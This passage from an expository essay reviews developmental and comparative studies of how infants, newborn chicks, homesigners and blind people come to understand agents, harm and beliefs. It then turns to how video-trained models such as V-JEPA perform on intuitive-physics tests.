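Spelke proposes that at around ten months, infants begin to see people as *social agents*, whose actions can be directed at an object and at another person at once. She suspects that learning language causes this change, though she calls it an open question whether it merely reflects the change instead. Someone who says "Look, a duck" is talking about the duck and also inviting the infant to look at it, and from about nine months, infants seem to pick up on both. When toys come out from behind a screen one at a time and a voice says "a truck" and then "a duck", infants infer that the screen hides two things, but they don't if the voice says "a toy" both times.

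If she is right, people need language to see one person as helping or hurting another, but they do not necessarily need anyone to tell them what hurting is or that it is bad. Language would supply a format for combining two things the infant already represents separately, so a machine that could combine them some other way would not need language.

Several psychologists dispute the timetable. Denis Tatone and Barbara Pomiechowska point to experiments in which infants of about four months expect people to share things fairly, which would require them to understand a transfer from one person to another. They also argue that younger infants may have the concept and still fail, because a scene with a giver, a receiver and an object allows for more possible goals than a scene with one person and a toy, and is harder to interpret. Even adults who watch someone take an object from an unresponsive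 owner tend to see only a person getting an object.

They also ask how the first speakers got the concept of a social agent, if infants acquire it from speakers who already have it. They add that many birds and mammals feed their young, so it would be surprising if no animal could recognise giving without learning a language. Susan Goldin-Meadow raises the case of deaf children who invent their own signs because nobody around them signs. Spelke accepts that if these children come to understand acts like giving as their signing develops, then this understanding depends on having a language rather than on learning one from others.

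### Helpers and hinderers

The most famous evidence that young infants do understand such acts is a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Then either a second shape pushed it up or a third pushed it down. When an experimenter later offered the infants the two pushers, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In a control version, the pushers moved an object that had no eyes and showed no sign of trying to get anywhere, and the infants had no preference. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants evaluate individuals by how they treat others.

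The hinderer does little harm, because the climber had already failed on its own and would probably have ended up at the bottom anyway. So the experiment mainly tests whether infants notice who furthers a goal and who opposes it. Hamlin and Wynn later used a scene closer to harm, in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either gives it back or runs away with it. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that returned the ball, and three-month-olds looked more at that puppet.

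Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a much simpler explanation of the hill experiment in 2012. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Infants may enjoy watching this, and they might like the helper just because they saw it with the bouncing. When Scarf's team moved the bouncing to the bottom of the hill, so that it followed the hinderer's push, infants tended to choose the hinderer. When the climber bounced in both places, the infants showed no preference.

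Hamlin replied that in Scarf's version the climber's eyes did not point steadily up the hill, so infants may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top. In a 2015 study of infants between six and ten months old, she varied where the climber's eyes pointed. The infants preferred the shape that pushed the climber up only if the climber had been looking at the hilltop. The pushes were the same in both cases, so a preference for upward pushes cannot explain the difference.

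Spelke suggests instead that infants look at and touch things out of curiosity, and that the helper is more interesting because it ends a string of failures and frees the climber to do something new. Infants might also see the helper as more capable without seeing it as kind. She adds that a push uphill is praiseworthy if the pusher wants the climber to succeed, but not if the pusher only wants the climber out of the way. She doubts that core knowledge could distinguish the two pushes, because they look the same and core knowledge builds on what infants perceive.

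Yet some experiments suggest that eight-month-olds can tell such intentions apart. In a 2013 study by Hamlin, they preferred a puppet that had tried and failed to help over one that had tried and failed to hinder. Brandon Woo and Spelke herself found that infants of this age preferred a puppet that wrongly believed it was helping over one that was helping without knowing it. If these results hold up, infants weigh intentions before they can speak, years before they reach the age of the preschoolers Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin tested. But both studies rely on which of two puppets an infant prefers, a kind of measure whose reliability has been questioned.

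### The replications

For their 2020 replication, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animated films of the hill and had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant study in many laboratories, then organised a much larger test. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues reported the results in 2025 in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and the analysis included 567 of them. When the climber tried to get up the hill, 49.34 per cent of infants preferred the helper. When an inanimate object replaced the climber, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split or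 from the other.

Lucca and colleagues read this as evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill experiment. They think the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, appears later, or does not exist. Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The results would still be compatible with a slight preference, but not with anything like the 26 out of 28 in the original study. If infants chose at random, a result that lopsided would come up less than twice in a million attempts. The procedure or the way it was carried out probably differed between the studies, since chance in 2007 is not a convincing explanation of the discrepancy.

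Nobody has yet established what caused the null result. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include both Hamlin and Lucca, look back on the consortium's first decade in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They say that the result could reflect the infants, the particular method or even some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that it is hard to tell which. All 37 laboratories used the same method, so a flaw in it would have affected all of them. The consortium's first project confirmed across 67 laboratories that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, so large studies of infants can detect real effects.

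Researchers who believe that infants make moral evaluations put more weight on the evidence as a whole. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis undertaken after the failed replication, combines 181 results from published and unpublished studies of helping, comforting and fairness. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, argue that the preference for kind characters remains robust in such analyses even when the failures are included. They also note that it has appeared with people, puppets and animated shapes, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one display explains all the results. But combining many small studies does not remove a bias that they share, and a preference in other scenes would not establish that infants prefer the helper in the hill scene.

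Woo and colleagues also ran new experiments with 141 eleven-month-olds, who watched recorded puppet shows over the internet. When one puppet always returned a lost ball and another always took it away, the infants looked more at the helper. When each puppet did the opposite once, after four consistent acts, the evidence for a preference was mixed, appearing in one planned analysis but not in others. The infants did not look longer at the inconsistent act, so they may not have noticed it. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. An adult who saw someone return a ball four times out of five could easily decide whom to trust, so whatever the infants are doing seems more fragile than a judgement of character.

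An infant's preference for a helper over a hinderer does not show that the infant judges hindering to be wrong. The infant might prefer the helper because it would make a useful companion, or because its actions are pleasant to watch. McMillan and colleagues point out that a longer look may express surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish between these. Current evidence that infants attribute goals to others is far stronger than evidence that they condemn those who thwart those goals.

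### Danger

Recognising that an event could hurt someone does not require taking sides, and infants may be able to do it without a concept of wrongness. They avoid some dangers to themselves quite early. In her classic "visual cliff" experiment, Eleanor Gibson placed crawling infants on a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered with invisible glass. Spelke recounts that infants typically refused to crawl over the deep side even when a parent called from across it, tapped the glass and assured them that it was safe.

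Infants may avoid a drop without understanding that it is dangerous for somebody else. Shari Liu and colleagues tested for this understanding in *Dangerous Ground* (2022). An animated character jumped over trenches that differed only in depth. The jumps were identical and the character never fell, so a deeper trench took no more effort to cross. Infants between twelve and fifteen months old still expected the character to choose the shallower trench. They also inferred that it preferred the goal for which it had crossed the deeper one. Liu and her colleagues found no sign of this inference in ten-month-olds, although infants of that age can infer preferences from effort.

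This is probably the closest that infant research comes to the child on the wall. To see the deeper trench as worse, the infants had to predict a fall that never happened and assume that the character would want to avoid it. They need not have had any idea of injury, since they could have regarded deep drops as places that agents keep away from.

Personal experience, testimony or mere growth could each explain the age difference. Between ten and fifteen months, many infants learn to walk, and they fall often. Their parents warn them about edges, and they begin to understand more of what their parents say. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare infants of the same age who differ in how much they have fallen or in how many words they understand.

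### What infants can show about machines

Infants cannot read, so their success shows that at least one kind of learner can attribute goals without written testimony. But they do hear speech, even before birth, so newborns respond differently to different languages. According to Spelke, infants begin to grasp parts of the meanings of very frequent words within months, but do not confidently master common words until about fourteen months. Testimony is therefore a much less plausible explanation of what infants do at three months than at fifteen.

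Infants also learn less well from recordings than from people who are with them. They do not pick up a language from the radio or from videos of an adult talking to a different baby, although they seem to learn from conversations they overhear in person. If something similar holds for goals and harm, a model trained on video may lack something unrelated to captions. An infant can drop a spoon and see who picks it up, whereas a model such as V-JEPA is trained only on what other people have filmed.

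Infants also feel pain and comfort. A baby that sees another fall and cry may be able to draw on its own falls, which would give it a reason to class falls as bad. A video model would have to find that reason some other way. Infants also have brains shaped by evolution. If Spelke is right about core knowledge, some of what they seem to learn by observation is knowledge they already have and apply to what they see. A three-month-old has been awake for fewer than a thousand hours, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million or more hours of video. The infant's success with so little experience may be better evidence about its brain than about how much can be learned from watching.

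A machine could in some respects provide better evidence than an infant of what can be learned by observation. If a network that started from random weights and saw only unlabelled film learned to predict that agents will act efficiently, observation would be the likely source, since the network would have neither a body nor an evolved brain. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the network's design, the choice of film, or the lack of a body or an evolved brain.

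The infant experiments can also serve as tests for models. Researchers can show a model Woodward's swapped toys or the circle that jumps over nothing, and measure its prediction error instead of looking time. They have already built a benchmark for machines from such studies. The choice of experiments matters, though. Several laboratories have found that infants expect efficient action, so a model that predicts it matches infants. A model that shows no preference for the helper on the hill would also match infants, because those who saw the climber in the large replication showed none.

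## Newborn animals, and people who grew up without language or sight

Three-month-olds expect people to reach efficiently, but by then they have been watching people for three months. To find out what watching contributes, researchers study learners who have never watched anything, or who have had to learn almost entirely by watching. Both kinds of learner still have whatever evolution gave them. A chick hatched in darkness has never seen anything move, so its preferences at first sight cannot come from watching. A deaf person in a family that doesn't sign can watch people for decades, but nobody can tell them much about what those people think. Someone born blind has never seen anything, but has heard people talk about how things look all their life.

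### Chicks hatched in darkness

A chick can walk within hours of hatching and soon attaches itself to a nearby moving object, usually its mother. Biologists call this imprinting. The chick chooses what to follow before it has learned anything about hens, so its first choices show what attracts it without experience.

In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched eggs in total darkness and tested each of 765 chicks once. Every chick first spent half an hour on a slow treadmill, still in the dark, because earlier work had shown that inborn preferences develop only if chicks have moved around. It then went into an 80-centimetre runway with a screen at each end, and for six minutes the experimenters timed how long it stayed near each screen.

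The screens showed only 13 moving dots, so the chicks could not choose by shape or colour. In the first film, the dots marked the joints of a walking hen. In the second, a single frame of that film rotated like a solid object, and in the third, the dots moved at random. The fourth kept the movement of each of the hen's dots unchanged but shifted its position by a centimetre, so that people no longer saw a hen but still saw some sort of creature.

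The chicks stayed longer near the walking hen than near the rotating or the random dots. But they liked the scrambled hen and a walking cat just as much as the walking hen, even though cats eat chicks. Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that chicks are drawn to the way vertebrates in general move. Two dots on the same part of a leg stay the same distance apart while both move toward and away from the body, which doesn't happen in a rolling stone or a swarm of specks.

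Simpler movements also attract chicks. In *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022) review experiments in which chicks preferred an object that started moving by itself to one that something else had knocked into motion. Chicks also preferred objects that moved along their longer axis, as most animals do. In another experiment, a red ball that suddenly sped up and then slowed down attracted them more than a ball moving at a constant speed, and two later studies replicated this. The preference vanished when a screen hid the changes in speed, so the chicks were reacting to those changes and not to the ball's average speed.

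Upward motion is another clue, because an object can fall without its own source of energy but usually needs one to keep rising. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, gave dark-hatched chicks a choice between a red disc moving up a screen and one moving down. The typical chick spent 60.5 per cent of its choosing time with the rising disc, or 63.2 per cent when the discs moved at a constant speed. When the alternative was a blank screen, the chicks almost always went to the falling disc, so they weren't avoiding it. The preference for rising discs is consistent but mild, and it could mislead a chick, since bubbles rise too.

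Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026), in *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, recorded 213 neurons in two chicks that were a week old and found 40 that responded differently to upward and downward motion. Only nine of the 40 responded more strongly to downward motion. In pigeons, owls and crows, most comparable neurons respond more strongly to downward motion. This difference may arise because chickens live on the ground. The chicks had been able to see for a week, so learning could have contributed, though the experimenters had trained them only with stationary discs.

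Chicks do not prefer every kind of movement. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a null result, for example. According to Lemaire and Vallortigara, nobody yet knows whether a chick can recognise a chase at first sight. A chase is the simplest scene in which one agent's goal involves another, and perhaps the simplest in which an agent is about to come to harm.

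### Newborn babies

Babies can't be raised in the dark or walk towards a screen as newborns, so researchers show them two films side by side within days of birth and measure where they look. In *A predisposition for biological motion displays in the newborn babies*, Simion and Regolin (2008) found that two-day-olds looked longer at dots that moved like an animal than at dots that didn't. The babies also looked longer at the animal-like dots when they were the right way up.

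Another experiment found that newborns prefer an object that starts moving by itself. In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) then tested how 48 babies between 12 hours and six days old responded to changes of speed. An object that only sped up, only slowed down, or slowed down and then sped up held their attention no longer than one moving steadily. When the object sped up and then slowed down, 11 of 13 babies looked at it more than at the steady one, though on average they gave it only 55 per cent of their looking time.

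One positive result in four experiments with about a dozen babies each is weak evidence. Even if newborns didn't care about speed, at least one of four such tests would come out significant nearly a fifth of the time. But the sequence that produced the positive result also attracts chicks, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Why attraction is not yet a concept of an agent

The runway experiments don't show whether a chick expects anything of what it approaches. An automatic door opens for people who walk towards it and stays shut for a parked car without expecting anything of them. An observer that attributed a goal to an animal would expect it, for instance, to go straight to its food once someone removes a barrier. A chick can walk up to 13 dots without making such a prediction, and a chick that treats a cat like a hen has not worked out what either of them wants.

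Torabian and Grossman (*When shapes are more than shapes*, 2023) distinguish seeing that something is alive from attributing goals or beliefs to it. The newborn experiments show at most that babies notice signs of life. Lunghi and Di Giorgio (*I like the way you move*, 2024) describe the newborn's preference as part of a coarse filter that steers attention towards living things, probably through evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain. On their account, infants work out goals and social meaning only later.

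Psychologists disagree about how infants acquire the concept of an agent. According to Spelke and other proponents of core knowledge, infants already have a system for representing agents, which self-propelled motion activates. A rival view is that infants have only general learning abilities and gradually notice which things move by themselves. Di Giorgio and colleagues favour a compromise in which infants are born sensitive to a few simple cues and learn the rest from what those cues make them look at. The newborn results fit the compromise well, but they don't exclude core knowledge, because a baby might have expectations about agents that don't affect where it prefers to look.

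Even a crude filter can help a learner a lot. A chick that heads for whatever moves like an animal usually ends up beside its mother, and can then learn what she looks like. This evolved preference in effect selects the chick's training examples. For a video model such as V-JEPA 2, people selected the examples by choosing film of human activities.

### Adults who never shared a language

Some deaf people in Nicaragua grow up in hearing families that don't sign, and don't attend a school for the deaf because they live too far from one or are too poor. They invent gestures, which researchers call homesign, and use them all their lives. These systems have some grammar, including a way of marking the subject of a sentence, but relatives understand them only in part and never use them with one another. Homesigners have jobs, friends and ordinary social lives, so they are about as close as human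 adults can come to having learned about people by watching and taking part, without being told.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four of them, aged 26 to 35, none of whom had spent more than a year and a half in school. To separate the effects of language and schooling, the study also tested six deaf adults who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language at school before the age of six, and eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had hardly been to school.

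The homesigners did well on three tasks about what can be seen:

- The experimenter held up two pictures back to back, with a cat on one side and a cap on the other, and asked what each person could see. Everybody in all three groups got this right.
- The experimenter put a toy truck or a mug on a turntable and asked participants to pick out, from four photographs, how it looked from the other side of the table. The three groups did about equally well. One homesigner and one Spanish speaker mostly chose their own view.
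- The experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid it face down and replaced the duck with a truck. Everybody knew that the photograph would show the duck.

The photograph is out of date in much the same way as a false belief, so the homesigners could keep in mind how things had been even when the scene in front of them was different.

In the false-belief task, the experimenters avoided stories and let participants make the mistake themselves. Each person chose a plate of four biscuits over plates of one and two, then found that the four were ceramic. Each person also matched tools to the objects they go with: a pen to paper, a jug of water to a glass, and a matchbox to a candle. When they opened the matchbox to light the candle, they found a key, which belonged with a padlock. Then a newcomer who had seen none of this came in. Participants marked on a picture what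 the newcomer would choose and earned five córdobas for each correct prediction. They had practised with stickers, some of them torn, so they knew they were supposed to think about what the other person would pick.

| Group | People | Shared language | Average schooling | Passed biscuits | Passed matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 | None | 0.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Deaf signers | 6 | From age 2 to 5 | 10.5 years | 3 | 1 |
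| Hearing Spanish speakers | 8 | From birth | 0.4 years | 4 | 3 |

Those who failed always predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, by taking the two real biscuits or matching the matchbox with the padlock, so they were not guessing. If they had forgotten about the trick, they would have gone by appearances and passed. After the newcomer had discovered the trick too, everybody predicted the next choice correctly. Gagne and Coppola conclude that homesigners understand that seeing leads to knowing, but may not grasp that someone who hasn't seen doesn't know.

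### How much the four homesigners can show

In the biscuit task, four of the twelve unschooled adults passed, all of them Spanish speakers. If the passes had fallen at random among the twelve, that would have happened about one time in seven. The four adults who didn't speak Spanish all failed, which is striking. But four is a very small group, so the most important comparison, with the unschooled Spanish speakers, is statistically weak.

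The Spanish speakers' scores are a bigger problem. Half of them failed the easier version, although they had used a full language all their lives. It is hard to believe that four adult farm workers and traders did not know that people can be mistaken. More likely, the task requires something besides the concept, such as practice with odd games set by strangers. Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling may help, and that people who rarely meet anyone unfamiliar get little practice working out what others don't know. Homesigners could fail the task for the same reasons.

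Another difficulty is that the researchers who ran the tests could hear. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they had no visible way of learning, for instance because someone called out from another room. A homesigner might reasonably assume that the newcomer had heard about the biscuits. But the experimenters stressed that the newcomer hadn't seen the game, and participants who lost money on the first trick did no better on the second.

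### A new sign language, and deaf children of hearing parents

Larger groups provide more support for the idea that language matters. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another before the 1970s. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* traces the change to a school in Managua that opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983.

The first children to arrive had no sign language to learn, so they made one up together, and later arrivals learned it from them. Researchers call these groups the first and second cohorts. In *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, the first cohort entered before 1986 and the second between 1986 and 1990. The second-cohort participants were nine years younger on average.

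Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that signers from the first cohort, who were older, passed false-belief tasks less often than those from the second. If experience of life were what mattered, the older signers should have done better. They also used fewer verbs such as "know" and "think" when they described films about people's beliefs and desires. According to Pyers and Senghas, the first cohort improved over the next two years as they picked up more of these verbs. But five of the six signers Gagne and Coppola tested had taken the same biscuit and matchbox tasks ten years earlier, and they had not improved at all.

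The age at which people learn a language seems to matter too. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describe a study of 22 Nicaraguan signers by Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl. Participants saw a cartoon, such as one of a boy who has hooked an old boot, and chose a picture of what he thought he had caught. Ten of the eleven who had learned to sign before age ten passed, but only four of the eleven who had learned after twelve did. When the late learners retold a film, they talked about what characters wanted and felt but tended to leave out ignorance and deception.

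Most deaf children have hearing parents who sign poorly or not at all. In the 1990s, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 deaf Australian children, nearly all from hearing families, whose average age was ten and a half. Only 35 per cent passed both versions of a test that most hearing children pass at about four. A second study, which used three false-belief tasks, showed that deafness itself was not the reason. Deaf children who had grown up with a signer at home passed an average of 2.7 tasks, compared with 2.5 for hearing preschoolers and 1.4 for deaf children who had learned to sign late.

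### Do nonverbal tests tell a different story?

A child who has trouble with language may fail because they misunderstand the question "Where will Sally look for her marble?", not because they misunderstand Sally's belief, so researchers have shown children a silent cartoon instead. A mouse hides in one of two boxes and moves to the other while a cat is away. The cat then comes back through a tunnel with an exit near each box. A child who expects the cat to be mistaken should look at the exit by the empty box. In a 2012 experiment with children about two years old, all ten hearing children looked there first, and none of the ten deaf children did. When the cat had seen the mouse move, eight of the ten children in each group looked at the correct exit.

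Taking away the words did not help the deaf children, and in some experiments they did worse without them. *False belief understanding in deaf children* (Meristo, Surian and Strid, 2024) reports tests of twelve children with cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals to the auditory nerve. These children did better than chance when an experimenter told the story aloud, but not on the silent cartoon or when they had to complete a story told in pictures. A spoken story may draw attention to what a character knows. The picture-story result is weak evidence, though, because the hearing children scored only 1.94 out of 3, close to the implanted children's 1.75.

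The silent cartoon is also open to doubt, because many laboratories have failed to replicate the experiments in which hearing infants seemed to anticipate mistaken actions. Meristo and Surian acknowledge these failures, as do de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*. Gagne and Coppola thought that homesigners might pass this kind of test, which nobody had yet given them. The standard tasks may also underestimate deaf children. Peterson and Henry Wellman found that deaf children of hearing parents could often explain why someone had acted on a false belief, even when they failed to predict such actions.

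### What language might be doing

Language could help in several ways, and only some of them involve testimony. People may tell a child that others can be wrong. Conversation may also expose the child to clashing points of view, from which the child builds the concept of a belief. Or the child may already have the concept and need conversation to practice using it. Meristo and Surian consider these possibilities compatible and do not choose between them. They add that the cause could be partly neurological. One study of children born blind found delays in understanding beliefs only when the blindness came from damage to the nervous system rather than the eyeball. No one has made the corresponding comparison in deaf children.

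De Villiers and de Villiers emphasise grammar. The sentence "Miriam thought that she had locked the door" can be true even if she had not locked it. It puts a false statement inside a true one, which a picture cannot easily do. Young children find such sentences hard. When told that a woman said she had found her slipper but had really found a mouse, three-year-olds answer that she said she had found a mouse. In a study that followed 258 children aged three to five over several months, understanding these sentences was the strongest direct predictor of success on false-belief tasks at the end. Vocabulary and the ability to hold back an obvious answer also mattered, but mostly indirectly. The link with grammar seems weaker in Cantonese, which hardly marks this construction.

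If grammar is what matters, a learner needs a way to represent a false statement as someone else's, and hearing people's opinions about minds is only one way to get it. In Spelke's proposal about social agents, language has a similar role.

Either way, the homesigners had difficulty only with other people's beliefs. They had no trouble working out what another person could see, and in the sticker game they took another person's tastes into account. None of these experiments tested whether they would recognise or condemn harm.

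### What blind people know about sight

In the seventeenth century, John Locke wrote of a blind man who, after much study, said that he understood what scarlet was and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that words cannot give anyone the idea of a colour they have never seen. If he was right, a blind person should learn little more from descriptions of sight than phrases to repeat.

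Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl named Kelli in their book *Language and Experience* (1985). When they told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look, she felt it all over. She used "look" to mean exploring with her own hands, but she understood that sighted people could see an object from a distance and that she could stop them by hiding it.

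The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have since studied blind adults' knowledge in much more detail. In a 2019 study, 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people judged how similar verbs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable. Like sighted people, blind people distinguished a long stare from a quick peek, and they distinguished verbs for light by how bright and how steady the light is. In the terms introduced earlier, the two groups showed high representational similarity for verbs related to sight.

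Blind people could have managed this by remembering many remarks by sighted people. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny tested that explanation in the same year by asking blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed least about colour. If blind people had relied on remembered descriptions, they should have known most about colour, because sighted people find it easier to put into words than an animal's shape or the texture of its skin. The groups agreed considerably about size, shape and texture, apparently because blind people worked these out from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

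Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 with colour alone. Blind adults had a better grasp of why things have the colours they do than of which colours they have. They were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, and saw no reason why two cars should. Their explanations were also similar: a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, and a car's usually doesn't.

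Blind people had built an understanding from what sighted people said that let them answer questions about objects nobody had described to them. This suggests that testimony can supply more than ready-made conclusions. A language model might build a similar understanding of pain without having felt any, learning what causes it, how severe it is and what people will give up to avoid it.

Blind people also learn through their other senses, however. They can hear a car before it reaches them, so they know first-hand what it is like to perceive something at a distance, and they can feel the shape of a cup. When someone describes seeing, they can compare the description with senses they have, whereas a text-only model can compare it only with other text. Similarity ratings also don't show whether a person knows what red looks like, and a learner that could say exactly which injuries hurt most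 might likewise have no idea what pain feels like.

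## Video-trained models tested on objects and physical events

Models such as V-JEPA learn from video without any text. Researchers have tested them mainly on objects and physical events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and should come out again. Objects are easier to study than goals or harm because they are visible in the video, and anyone can check whether they behave as physics requires. They are a good test of how much a model can learn by predicting video.

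### How a prediction error becomes a measure of surprise

V-JEPA learns by predicting representations of the blocks hidden from a clip, which it divides into small pieces. Each piece is 16 pixels square and two frames deep, so sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels make 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 pieces. The encoder turns each visible piece into a list of numbers, using the other visible pieces as context. The predictor receives these lists, along with a placeholder for each missing piece that gives only its position, and predicts a list for each missing piece. Training brings the predicted lists closer to those that the trailing copy of the encoder computes from the complete clip.

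Engineers call the space of such lists of numbers a feature space. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, but training favours features that the model can predict from the rest of the clip.

To test the trained model, Garrido and colleagues hide the future instead of blocks. The encoder gets the first C frames of a short window starting at frame t, and the predictor works out representations for the rest. The surprise at that point is

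S(t) = ‖ p(f(first C frames)) − f̄(later frames) ‖₁

with the same symbols as in the training formula, except that f̄ still processes the whole window before the program picks out the later frames. The window then moves along two frames and the program repeats the calculation. Averaging S(t) over each film gives the scores that the researchers compare within a pair.

The differences are small. In films about hidden objects, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible films and 0.56 for possible ones, and the error varied by more than that among films of the same kind. The method works because the two films in a pair are identical except for the impossible event, so most of the error cancels out when they are compared.

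V-JEPA never had to predict the future during training, because each hidden block stayed hidden for the whole clip. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each clip during training, the model did slightly worse on the physics test. Hiding scattered pieces instead of blocks lowered the score by only about five points. They infer that predicting in a learned feature space matters more than what is hidden.

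### The 2025 results

Garrido and colleagues used two sets of computer-simulated videos, IntPhys and GRASP, and one set of real footage, InfLevel-lab. The largest V-JEPA model picked the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50. VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels instead of features, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when the researchers asked them in words which video broke the laws of physics. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what such models can do now.

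The team also trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos. The table lists the properties on which it reliably beat untrained networks, with the percentage of pairs it got right.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Hidden objects still exist | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Objects move along continuous paths | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
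| GRASP | Hidden objects still exist | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Objects move along continuous paths | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Objects need support to stay up | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Lifeless objects don't change course by themselves | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Hidden objects still exist | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on GRASP's tests of colour, solidity (objects don't pass through each other) or collisions. It also showed none on InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity, but those tests depend on an earlier scene that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it could not have used that scene.

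These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the value of C that gave each model its highest score on each property. With a single value of C throughout, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

The team also compared the largest V-JEPA with people recruited online, who had judged IntPhys films one at a time. Across random pairs of one possible and one impossible film about hidden objects, the model rated the impossible film as more plausible 19 per cent of the time, and people did so 24 per cent of the time. Both did much worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. For objects that jumped to another place out of sight, the error rate was 44 per cent for the model and 47 per cent for people, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

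### Does this make core knowledge unnecessary?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. They have good evidence that this is true of machines. Nobody built the idea of an object into V-JEPA, and untrained networks of the same design mostly scored near chance, so the model must have learned from its training videos that objects still exist when hidden.

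This doesn't show that infants learn the same way. V-JEPA still did well when trained on only 128 hours of video, but it went through them about two thousand times, the equivalent of 30 years of video, whereas an infant lives through each hour only once. V-JEPA also learned about continuous paths but not about solidity, so it acquired only part of what Spelke attributes to the infant's object system. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it may have missed solidity because collisions are too rare in the training videos or too quick for the model's low frame rate. They also raise the possibility that a learner has to handle objects to understand how they interact, much as Piaget thought.

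### Film from children's heads

Tutorial videos are very different from what a baby sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They tested it on IntPhys 2, a newer set of videos with moving shadows, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera.

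The model scored 50 per cent, which is chance. But V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52. The V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54, and a pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 53. People had scored 96 in an earlier study. Su and colleagues argue that more video, or video closer to what a child sees, may not be enough for current models, and that a learner may also need information about its own movements and actions.

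The result counts against the claim that V-JEPA has a general grasp of physics, since the successes on IntPhys did not carry over to more realistic scenes. It is weaker evidence about children's experience, because every model scored near chance and the scores therefore can't be used to tell which kind of video teaches more. The SAYCam model also had very little training, about 467,000 clips (some 260 hours) according to its saved record, compared with about 276 million clips for the largest original V-JEPA. Undertraining can't fully explain the low scores, though, because the model trained on tutorials was fully trained and did hardly better.

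### The Zero-shot World Model

A different model design learned much more from similar video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used BabyView, 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 children, mostly recorded before they turned three. They estimate that this is about three months of waking experience.

The Zero-shot World Model learns from pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. It is given the whole first frame and random patches covering a tenth of the later one, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model needs the patches mainly to work out what has moved. On other videos, revealing 1 per cent of the later frame cut the model's error by 65 per cent, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by 90 per cent.

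"Zero-shot" means that the model gets no examples or labels for the tasks in the tests. Aw and colleagues get answers from it by making a small change to its input, running it again and comparing the two predictions:

- To follow a point, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame and look for where the dot turns up in the predicted second frame.
- To judge which of two points is farther away, they follow both points from a left-eye image to a right-eye image. The nearer one shifts more.
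- To find the outline of a cup, they move one patch of the cup and see what else the model moves with it. They keep the corners of the picture fixed, because otherwise the model might treat the change as a movement of the camera.

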